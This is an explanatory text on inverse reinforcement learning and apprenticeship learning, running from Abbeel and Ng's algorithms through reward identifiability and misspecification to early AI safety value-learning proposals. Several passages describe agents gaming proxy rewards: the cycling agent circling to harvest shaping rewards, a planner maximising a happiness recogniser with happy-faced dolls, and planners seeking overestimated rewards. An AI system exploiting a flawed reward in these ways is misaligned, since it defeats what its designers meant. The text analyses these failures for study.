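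The method described so far is the max-margin version. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version, which needs no quadratic programming inside the loop. It keeps a single point μ̄, the totals of a mixture of the policies found so far. After each round of planning it draws a straight line from μ̄ to the new policy's totals and moves μ̄ to the place on that line nearest to μ_E. The next weights are simply what is still missing:

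w = μ_E − μ̄

The next reward function gives positive weight to features the current mixture has too little of and negative weight to those it has too much of. The length of w is the remaining distance to the expert, and the loop stops when this distance falls to ε. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) still sets its reward weights in proportion to this kind of difference in features.

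### A gardener with two features

Suppose a gardener spends each day in the orchard, in the greenhouse or indoors. The two features are a day in the orchard and a day in the greenhouse. If we multiply each feature's discounted total by 1 − γ, a feature present every day has a total of 1. Staying indoors every day gives (0, 0), the orchard every day gives (1, 0), and the greenhouse every day gives (0, 1). Every other policy gives a point in the triangle with these corners.

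The expert goes to the orchard three days in five and to the greenhouse on the other two, choosing at random each morning, so μ_E is (0.6, 0.4). The learner's first policy is to stay indoors. The projection version then runs as follows:

| Round | Current mixture μ̄ | Guessed weights | Distance to expert | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 | (0, 1) |
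| 3 | (0.424, 0.294) | (0.176, 0.106) | 0.21 | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (0.521, 0.245) | (0.079, 0.155) | 0.17 | (0, 1) |

In round 1 both features fall short of the expert's, the orchard by more, so the planner sends the gardener to the orchard every day. The nearest point to the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0). That mixture has the right amount of orchard and no greenhouse, so the weights in round 2 reward only the greenhouse. These weights are very wrong as a description of what the gardener values, since she spends most of her time in the orchard, but they give the right direction in which to look for the next policy.

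By the end of round 2 the learner has found all three corners, and the mixing calculation already has an exact answer, which is to use the orchard policy with probability 0.6 and the greenhouse policy with probability 0.4. The max-margin version checks the whole list every round, so it would stop here. The projection version stores only μ̄, and it approaches the expert more slowly because the first policy, staying indoors, still has weight in the mixture. That weight is 28 per cent at the start of round 3 and 23 per cent at the start of round 4.

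Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection version is essentially a general optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. This slow zigzag is a known weakness of that method, with a known fix: adding steps that take weight away from bad early choices. When Zahavy and colleagues tested the fix on a small grid and a driving simulator, the learner reached the expert's totals faster.

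A reward function explains the gardener's behaviour if no other policy is worth more than hers. With weights w₁ for the orchard and w₂ for the greenhouse, her policy is worth 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂. Going to the orchard every day is worth w₁, which is no more than her policy's value only if w₂ is at least w₁. Going to the greenhouse every day is worth w₂, so w₁ must also be at least w₂. Her behaviour is therefore optimal only if the two weights are equal and not negative.

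None of the guesses in the table has equal weights, and under each of them the gardener would do better to spend all her time in one place. The learner still finds a policy that earns the same reward as hers, whatever the weights are.

### Planning once with the right weights

Suppose instead that a learner works in two separate steps. It first correctly infers that only equal weights explain the gardener, then gives a planner the weights (0.5, 0.5). Every policy that avoids staying indoors is worth 0.5, so the planner may return any of them. Since planners usually return a policy with no randomness, a likely result is choosing the orchard every day. That policy's totals are (1, 0), which is 0.57 away from the expert's.

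If the gardener really is indifferent between the two places, the orchard-only policy is as good as hers. But Abbeel and Ng do not assume that the expert is optimal. Suppose her true weights are 0.2 for the orchard and 0.8 for the greenhouse, and she goes to the orchard too often out of habit. Her own policy is then worth 0.44, and the orchard-only policy is worth 0.2. A policy that matches her totals is also worth 0.44, because this holds whether or not her choices are optimal. Small errors in the inferred weights also cause problems. With 0.51 for the orchard and 0.49 for the greenhouse, going to the orchard every day is the only optimal policy.

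Awkward ties like the one in this example are hard to avoid. Zahavy and colleagues note that if an expert is optimal for some reward, the expert's totals lie on the boundary of the attainable totals. Whenever they fall on an edge or a face between corners, as the gardener's do, any weights that make the expert optimal also make the neighbouring corners optimal.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes a more general objection to planning only once. Demonstrations do not show how policies other than the expert's would score under the expert's reward, so if a planner returns one of those policies, nothing in the demonstrations limits how badly it does. Abbeel and Ng's loop avoids this problem by measuring each policy the planner returns and comparing its totals with the expert's. The loop's final policy may be a mixture that is not optimal for the last reward it guessed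 or for any other.

A policy can also match the gardener's totals without behaving as she does. The mixed policy that matches them goes to the orchard for ever with probability 0.6 and to the greenhouse for ever with probability 0.4, whereas she never keeps to one place for ever. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, show how to turn any such mixture into a single policy with the same totals. In each state, the new policy takes each action with the same relative frequency as the mixture. In this example, it goes to the orchard with probability 0.6 each morning, as the gardener does.

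The two versions are equally good under every reward built from the two features. But if she divides her time because plants die after a week without water, the coin-tossing version is worse, since it always lets one set of plants die. No weights on "a day in the orchard" and "a day in the greenhouse" can express that reason, so the guarantee does not cover it. A feature for dead plants would fix this, but someone has to think of adding it.

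### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

The loop always comes to an end because of what planning does to the distance. The expert's policy is one of those that the planner could have returned. So the planner's answer scores at least as high as the expert under the current weights, and moving μ̄ towards it always reduces the distance to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng show that, as long as the distance is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most

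√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)

The distance starts at no more than √k / (1 − γ), since each of the k totals lies between 0 and 1 / (1 − γ). Both versions therefore stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The number of states doesn't appear, although it does affect how long each round of planning takes.

The bound is far above what the method seems to need in practice. With 64 features, the formula in the proof allows about 8.6 million rounds to bring the distance, rescaled by 1 − γ, down to 0.01. Abbeel and Ng's plots of actual runs stop at 30 rounds. Zahavy and colleagues later removed the logarithm from the bound, and Syed and Schapire used a different rule for updating the weights to get a bound that grows only with log k.

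So far the learner has known the expert's totals exactly. With m recorded trajectories it has only an estimate, and Abbeel and Ng prove that the result is still within ε of the expert's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

The number of demonstrations needed grows a little faster than the number of features. It does not depend on the number of states or on how complicated the expert's policy is, because the learner only has to estimate k averages accurately, one for each feature.

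The formula is again conservative. It gives about 19,000 trajectories for 15 features, an error of at most 0.1 in average reward per step and 95 per cent confidence. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, which also has 15 features, used one trajectory.

Planning is never exact in large problems, but the loop tolerates some error. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, show that if the planner returns policies within ε_RL of optimal, the ε² in the bound on the number of rounds becomes ε² − ε_RL. The planner's error must therefore be smaller than the square of the acceptable final error. For a final error of 0.1, the planner's error must be below 0.01.

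In the projection version, when the distance to the expert falls to ε, the weights also have length ε, so the expert's value under those weights exceeds the current mixture's by only ε². A planner with a larger error than that may return a policy that brings no improvement.

Abbeel and Ng also allow for a true reward that is not quite a weighted sum of the features. The resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the best weighted sum's largest error in any state.

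### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on their 128 by 128 grid. They gave each of the 64 blocks a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive reward otherwise, so about six blocks had a positive reward. The expert followed an optimal policy, and γ was 0.99. When the learner was given the expert's exact totals, the two versions approached them at similar speeds over 40 runs, with the projection version slightly faster.

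Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recorded trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and compared the method with three ways of copying the expert's actions. The first was the cell-by-cell mimic. The second and third treated all 256 cells of a block alike. The second chose actions at random in the proportions the expert used in that block, and the third always took the expert's most frequent action there.

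With few demonstrations, the block-based copiers did better than the mimic because they learned something about a whole block from each example. But they never matched the expert, however much data they had, because an expert heading for a reward has to act differently in different parts of the same block. Abbeel and Ng's method needed only a few trajectories to come close to the expert's performance, and fewer still when the researchers specified which blocks had rewards.

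Abbeel and Ng's scoring favoured their method because they reported the value of the best policy on the learner's final list, and finding that policy requires the true reward. In real use, a person who can recognise good behaviour would have to choose a policy from the list, or the learner would have to mix them. According to the theory, mixing would also come close to the expert's performance, so the methods would probably rank the same, but the plot does not show this.

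### Five ways to drive

The second test was a driving simulator. A car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer to any lane or leave the road on either side, and sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a collision. Five features record the car's position across the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a crash.

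One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

- nice: avoid collisions above all, and prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road
- nasty: hit as many cars as possible
- right lane nice: stay in the right lane but leave the road to avoid cars there
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right but come back to hit cars in the right lane
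- middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars

At ten samples a second, each demonstration gave 1,200 samples. The loop ran for 30 rounds per style, with a planner that solved a simplified version of the simulator, and Abbeel and Ng then picked a policy by inspection. They report that the learned policy showed the demonstrated style in every case. Since nobody had written down a true reward, they had no score to report, but they did publish the totals and weights for the more interesting features. The figures for collisions, as shares of driving time, are these:

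| Style | Expert's collisions | Learned policy's collisions | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.009 |

Two minutes of demonstration by the nasty driver were enough for the learner to give collisions a positive weight, the largest listed for that style, and to plan a policy that spent slightly more time in collisions than the driver had. The method includes no information about the purpose of driving, so it treats a crash as one more feature whose total it should match.

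The match was closer for some styles than for others. The nice driver and its learned policy both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and its learned policy 32 per cent, but both hit a lot of cars, which was presumably what mattered to a person choosing by eye.

Abbeel and Ng say that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The nice driver's lane weights are in the intended order, with 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. The driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but their weights are practically equal.

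The middle-lane driver is a clearer case of a wrong reward. This driver was supposed to be indifferent to other cars, but the weight on collisions is slightly positive, so the reward function, taken literally, favours crashing. This makes little difference on this highway because the weight for being in the middle lane, 0.813, is much larger. If the middle lane were closed, a planner with these weights might start to steer towards other cars.

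### Scale, surroundings and the true reward

The guarantee treats errors of the same size in any two features as equally serious, so its value depends on that assumption. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that this amounts to knowing the correct scale of every feature in advance. For the nice driver, the learned policy was in collision 0.01% of the time and spent 4 percentage points too little time in the left lane. The collision error is far smaller, but if a moment in collision is ten thousand times as bad as a moment in the wrong lane, it is much more serious.

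Neu and Szepesvári tested this on 10 by 10 grids with five features. They replaced the features with random combinations of them, which could still express the true reward exactly. The average error of the max-margin version rose from 0.047 to 0.070. Their own method adjusts the reward until the resulting policy resembles the expert's, and its error stayed close to zero. When they added noise to the features instead, the error was 0.247 for the max-margin version and 0.016 for their method. They also found the projection version less reliable than the max-margin one. They measured error by how far the learner's choice of actions differed from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's method does not try to minimise that difference, so the comparison favours Neu and Szepesvári's method, but the sensitivity to scale follows from the mathematics regardless of these results.

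A second limit is that the learner matches the expert's totals on only one road, with one set of transition probabilities. A policy that matched the driver on a dry road is as out of date in the rain as a clone would be. Adapting to the rain means planning again with the learned weights, and the theory guarantees nothing about those weights. The guarantee therefore does not support Abbeel and Ng's argument for learning a reward, which was that rewards are transferable.

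Learned weights can still work in new settings in practice. In 2008 Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a four-legged robot to cross rough ground using a reward with 25 features. They marked the best path for the body and about 20 good footholds on a fairly simple practice board, learned weights from these, and then planned routes over terrain not used in training. The robot crossed that terrain, which is the evidence that the method works. This is much closer to recovering a reward and then planning with it.

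Abbeel and Ng called the 2004 algorithm's choice of weights an inverse reinforcement learning step, but noted that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function. They wrote that the algorithm's guarantees "only depend on (approximately) matching the feature expectations".

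## Why behaviour does not settle the reward, and what planning does with the error

A learned reward was supposed to be useful in new environments, which Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover. But the same behaviour is often consistent with more than one reward function, and a planner in a new environment acts on whichever one the learner chose.

### Closing room B

In the three-room example, an expert always goes to room B. The rewards (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 0) for rooms A, B and C explain this equally well, and a planner given either one also goes to B. If B is locked, the planner goes to C with the first reward and to A with the second. The reward that Ng and Russell's linear program returned for middling penalties, (0, 1, 0), gives the planner no reason to prefer A or C over the other.

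If the expert's true reward is (0, 1, 0.5) and the learner has inferred (0.5, 1, 0), the machine stays in A forever and earns nothing, while staying in C would have been worth 5. The loss is much larger if the true reward is (0.9, 1, −1) and the learner has inferred (0, 1, 0.5). The machine then stays in C, which is worth −10, when staying in A would have been worth 9. Tests with B open would not have exposed either mistake, because all these rewards lead to the same behaviour there.

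More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the expert never has to choose between A and C. Half the rewards that fit the old behaviour rank A above C and the other half do the reverse, so a learner that picks one at random has an even chance of sending the machine to the wrong room.

Planning makes the problem worse when there are more rooms. Suppose there are a hundred rooms besides B, all truly worth 0, and the learner, lacking evidence, assigns each a random reward between −1 and 1. When B closes, the planner goes to the room with the highest assigned reward, which will be about 0.98 on average. Because planners choose the highest estimate, they tend to end up where the learner has overestimated most. Something similar happens when a machine optimises a trained reward model too hard.

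### Changes to the reward that make no difference

Some errors in the reward are harmless, such as a different scale or zero point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. They were studying reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise take a long time to find.

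Shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, can teach an agent badly wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that gets a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching a goal. A designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 every two moves, without limit, by going back and forth. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal and did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

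The remedy is to take the 3 back whenever the bicycle retreats. In general, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

since every later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, and their order stays the same. This is true whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the discount factor does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other addition can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse needs an assumption about the transition probabilities.

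An optimal expert's behaviour therefore cannot reveal which potential, if any, is part of her reward. Planning doesn't require this information, but someone who reads the reward to learn what the expert enjoys could be misled. If room C has a potential of 10 and the other rooms have 0, shaping adds 9 for entering C, subtracts 1 for each step spent staying there and subtracts 10 for leaving. The new reward makes the expert seem to have strong feelings about C, although she behaves exactly as before.

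The closed room is a different problem. No potential, constant or change of scale turns (0, 1, 0.5) into (0.5, 1, 0).

### Which errors matter for which use

Some reward functions produce identical data, so a learner cannot tell them apart even with unlimited observations. This ambiguity is harmless if all of them also give the same answer in the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which ambiguities are harmless for which purposes.

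Suppose a learner sees the whole policy of an optimal expert who, when several actions are equally good, sometimes takes each of them. The rewards that fit this policy are exactly those with the same optimal policies as the true reward in that environment. A planner that uses any of them in the same environment will therefore find a policy that is optimal under the true reward, so the ambiguity in the reward is harmless there.

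An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about her reward than one who makes none. IRL researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(βd), where d is the action's long-run value minus that of the best action and β measures how reliable the person is. Worse mistakes are then rarer than smaller ones. In the three rooms, with β = 5 and rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, the expert goes to B 90 per cent of the time, to C 9 per cent and to A 1 per cent. If the rewards for A and C are swapped, so are their percentages. A learner who trusts this model can therefore tell from the expert's mistakes where she would go if B closed, which a perfect expert would not reveal because she would always go to B.

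Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. This second change can make the reward unusable in other environments.

On a dry road, the best attainable values are 3.6 behind the lorry, 10 on the clear road and −50 in a wreck. Using these values as potentials gives the shaped reward in the table below, with rewards of 0 once the driver is on the clear road or in a wreck. Overtaking on a dry road then earns an average of 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × (−48.6) = 0. The last column replaces the rewards for both outcomes of overtaking with that average.

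| | Shaped reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake, reach the clear road | 5.4 | 0 |
| Overtake, end in a wreck | −48.6 | 0 |
| Hang back | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Best action on a dry road | overtake | overtake |
| Best action in the rain | hang back | overtake |

On a dry road, an optimal driver would act the same under the averaged reward as under the true one, and so would a Boltzmann-rational driver. In the rain, a planner with the shaped reward correctly hangs back, because overtaking is worth 0.7 × 5.4 + 0.3 × (−48.6) = −10.8 and hanging back for ever is worth −3.6. A planner with the averaged reward overtakes in the wet, because that reward was calculated with the dry-road odds. Learning a reward was supposed to prevent this mistake, which a clone of the driver's actions would also make.

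Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For the actions whose transition probabilities change in a new environment, some reward function fits all the old data and gives those actions whatever average rewards one chooses in the new environment. The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. Ng and Russell's algorithms allow rewards to depend only on the current state, which rules out this construction, but such rewards can also fail to transfer, as the closed room shows.

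### Watching the expert in several environments

A learner could close B and see where the expert goes, but most early work did not experiment in this way. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that this work used data from one fixed environment, or a few given ones, to mimic optimal behaviour there, and did not aim to generalise to new tasks.

Amin and Singh showed how much a learner can gain by choosing the environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may also value passing through a square y on the way, but its behaviour does not show whether it does. In another maze, x is eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent goes to y. With the discount factor of 0.8 that they used in their experiments, y must therefore be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, as much as x.

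If the learner can set the transition probabilities, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The learner first has the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a lottery that leads to either the best or the worst. The learner adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the range of possible rewards, so seven rounds bring the error below 1 per cent. In the three rooms, an agent with the reward (0, 1, 0.5) would be indifferent between C and an even chance of A or B, so C's reward must be halfway between theirs. One environment can include such a choice for every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

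Nobody can rearrange the real world so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. For comparison, they applied Ng and Russell's selection rule to single mazes, trying 100 random mazes and ten values of the penalty λ. Even the best combination left an error of more than 5 in at least one square. They also proved that a learner who can try several mazes has a nearly optimal strategy, which is to choose each maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

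Two environments can be enough to identify the reward if the expert is noisy in a known way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows why one is not. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The paper proves that the n numbers left free are the long-run values of the states, and that for any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces both them and the observed policy. The expert's choices depend on both an action's immediate reward and what it leads to later, and the learner cannot separate the two from one environment.

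A second environment, or a second expert with the same rewards and a different discount factor, provides the missing equations. If the two cases differ enough, they determine the reward up to an added constant. Small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the cases are too similar.

Choosing what to observe also helps within a single environment. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) developed a method that picks the situations from which a noisy expert should start her demonstrations. They proved a bound on the expected number of demonstrations it needs to produce a policy that is probably close to optimal. One earlier method chose situations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It could keep choosing a "jail" state forever, because no action there makes any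 difference, so the expert acts at random however much the learner has already learned. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner is given β, the expert's reliability.

### Experts who are not optimal

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They call whatever connects a person's reward to her policy, including her biases and mistakes, a "planner". They model a person as a planner and a reward, and an observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

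At least three such pairs explain why someone always goes to B:

- She gets a reward of 1 for going to B and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- She gets −1 for going to B and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- She has no preferences, and going to B is simply what she does.

A machine that plans for the first person takes her to B. One that plans for the second keeps her out of B, and one that plans for the third may do anything. We can't distinguish the first two people by closing rooms, because the worst action under −R is the best action under R in every environment, so Amin and Singh's experiments would not help here.

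Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a compatible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the hypothesis that a woman hates B and always does what she hates most, strange as it seems. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both her reward and how she acts on it, this hypothesis is hardly more complicated than the one in which she likes B, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

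The explanation that the person has no preferences also does well on this measure. A program can produce her policy by running the true planner on the true reward, however complicated they are. A few more lines can label the result "what she does, whatever the reward" and set the reward to zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the true one. By preferring simplicity, a learner may well find a compact account of how someone behaves, but it still can't distinguish what she wants from her errors.

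Mindermann and Armstrong prove this for programming languages in which such basic operations are short. They also conjecture, with only informal arguments, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify how much of each price was due to bias, which can't be worked out from the prices alone. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity still gives no way to choose between R and −R.

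In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, on Arbital, Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it wide open.

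Christiano argues that accurate prediction, the usual measure of a model, is not enough when the goal is to do better than the person being modelled. A perfect model of a weak chess player plays weak chess. To play better on her behalf, a machine needs to know which of her moves were mistakes, and a record of her moves doesn't include that. Someone who assumed that she plays optimally would conclude that she wants to lose. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Abbeel and Ng did not need such a model because their apprentice only had to match the expert.

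Christiano accepts that inferring goals works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it works for designing a city or running a company. Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that the task is hopeless, since people constantly judge what others want and when they act irrationally, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them.

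### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A nearly correct assumption about how people choose may not give a nearly correct reward. Suppose the expert in the three rooms has the reward (0, 1, 0.5) and is more reliable than before, with β = 10. According to the Boltzmann model, she goes to B 98.9 per cent of the time, to C 1.1 per cent and to A about 0.01 per cent. Now suppose she actually goes to A 2 per cent of the time, for some reason outside the model. The model is wrong by two percentage points, but the learner concludes that she prefers A to C. If B closes, the machine takes her to A when she would rather go to C. The error needed to reverse the ranking gets smaller as the expert becomes more reliable.

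In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate set out to find exactly which errors in each standard model of behaviour a learner can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that for a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

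A small error in the discount factor γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward. A reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰ if γ is 0.9, and by about three times as much if γ is 0.91. A learner that confuses these two values will misjudge, by the same factor of three, how large the reward must be to explain someone's patience. For a reward 1,000 steps away, the factor is about 60,000.

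These theorems show that a small error can cause a large one, not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models of human behaviour from psychology and found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. However, Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis of the same title, argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of error, and that ambiguity and modelling errors will both remain except perhaps in very narrow domains.

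### Better assumptions and other evidence

One response is to put more psychology into the model. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but experiments suggest that people care too much about the immediate future and are sensitive to risk. According to Skalse and Abate, researchers have built IRL methods for both tendencies. Each method corrects for a bias, but someone must first identify the tendency and decide that it is a bias.

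Another response is to learn the biases from data. In a 2020 interview with the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley, discussed an attempt to learn both what people want and how they fall short of it. One version started with a nearly rational planner and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour. Starting there is a normative assumption, because it favours the explanation that a woman wants B over the explanation that she hates B and always does the worst thing, which would make her very far from rational. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and his co-authors ran into significant practical difficulties.

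A learner can also ask for comparisons instead of demonstrations. To find out whether someone prefers A or C, it can show her a visit to each and ask which was better, without waiting for B to close. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between pieces of behaviour, including single moves, can determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. This requires unlimited comparisons and a person whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern, in which she chooses the worse option more often when the two are close in value.

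A person's comparisons reveal less if she never makes mistakes, because they then give only an order. Knowing that a driver ranks the clear road above the lorry and the lorry above a wreck doesn't tell us whether the clear road is worth a one in ten chance of a wreck. Mistakes show how large the differences are, but only if the model of the mistakes is right. So a learner who uses comparisons still depends on a model of the person, although this model only has to describe how she judges behaviour, not how she plans.

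Even a person who answers every question perfectly will never be asked about most of what she values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom, a preference most people never have occasion to show. He proposes that machines should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. Many things matter to people because of what they lead to, so a machine that knows someone's basic concerns and her beliefs about the world can work out much of what else she values.

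His main example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, solely because it lowers her risk of flu. An IRL learner might instead record being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. If the flu died out, a machine planning with that reward would keep vaccinating her, while one whose reward was for avoiding flu would stop.

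De Font-Reaulx's proposal addresses how values extend to new situations, which is what the closed room tests. It would not reveal whether the expert prefers A or C unless the learner knew what she goes to the rooms for. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, but no experiments. He assumes that people pursue their basic concerns sensibly given what they believe, which is the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong consider unavoidable. He leaves open what a machine should do when those beliefs are false. If someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, the machine could help him get cigarettes or act on what he would want if he knew the risks, and his behaviour doesn't determine which is right.

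## How AI safety researchers adopted the two steps

An inferred reward is least reliable when a machine leaves the setting where it watched people, or tries to do better than they did. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep very capable AI systems from doing harm, wanted machines to do both. By the time Russell proposed using IRL for AI safety, in about 2015, several of them had already suggested that a machine should learn what people value and then maximise it.

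### Value learners before IRL

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. A more powerful machine would then act to maximise the happiness that this system recognised. Nate Soares (2015) uses this suggestion as a warning in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A world full of cheap mechanical dolls with happy faces would score highest, because the recogniser has no information about the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling. Hibbard later accepted the criticism but kept the idea of learning, arguing in a book on ethical AI (Hibbard, 2014) that nobody can write human values down as rules and that machines should learn them statistically.

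The maximising step came from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, whereas a reward function assigns one to each step. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) assumes that a future AI's goals will take the form of a utility function over states of the world.

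They illustrate the danger with an all-powerful genie who will return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. If we tell the genie that only pleasure matters, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. Because the genie plans perfectly, the result depends entirely on the principles we give it, and we get only one chance to give them.

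Daniel Dewey gave value learning a mathematical form in 2011, in a paper called *Learning What to Value*. According to *value learning*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, he first argued against simply training a machine with rewards, because it might maximise the rewards at the expense of what they were meant to encourage. His own agent starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability for each. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how it chooses. For each action, the agent considers every possible future history, meaning everything it would have observed and done by the end. It then asks how likely each utility function would be in the light of that history, and how good the history would be according to each:

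value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h), summing over histories h and utility functions U

Suppose a drone has a sandwich for someone who may want it at home, with probability 0.6, or at work, with probability 0.4. The sandwich is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one, so flying straight home is worth 0.6. The drone could also phone first to find out where to go, but the sandwich would cool and its value would drop to 0.9. Phoning is still the better choice, and would be as long as the delay lowered the sandwich's value by less than 0.4.

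A drone that recovered the most probable utility function and then planned with it would fly straight home and earn 0.6 on average. Dewey's formula has no point at which learning stops and planning starts. The phone call is an action like any other, and its value comes from the better delivery it makes possible. This makes his agent different from both a single pass through the two steps and Abbeel and Ng's loop, which uses the planner to find a policy that matches the expert.

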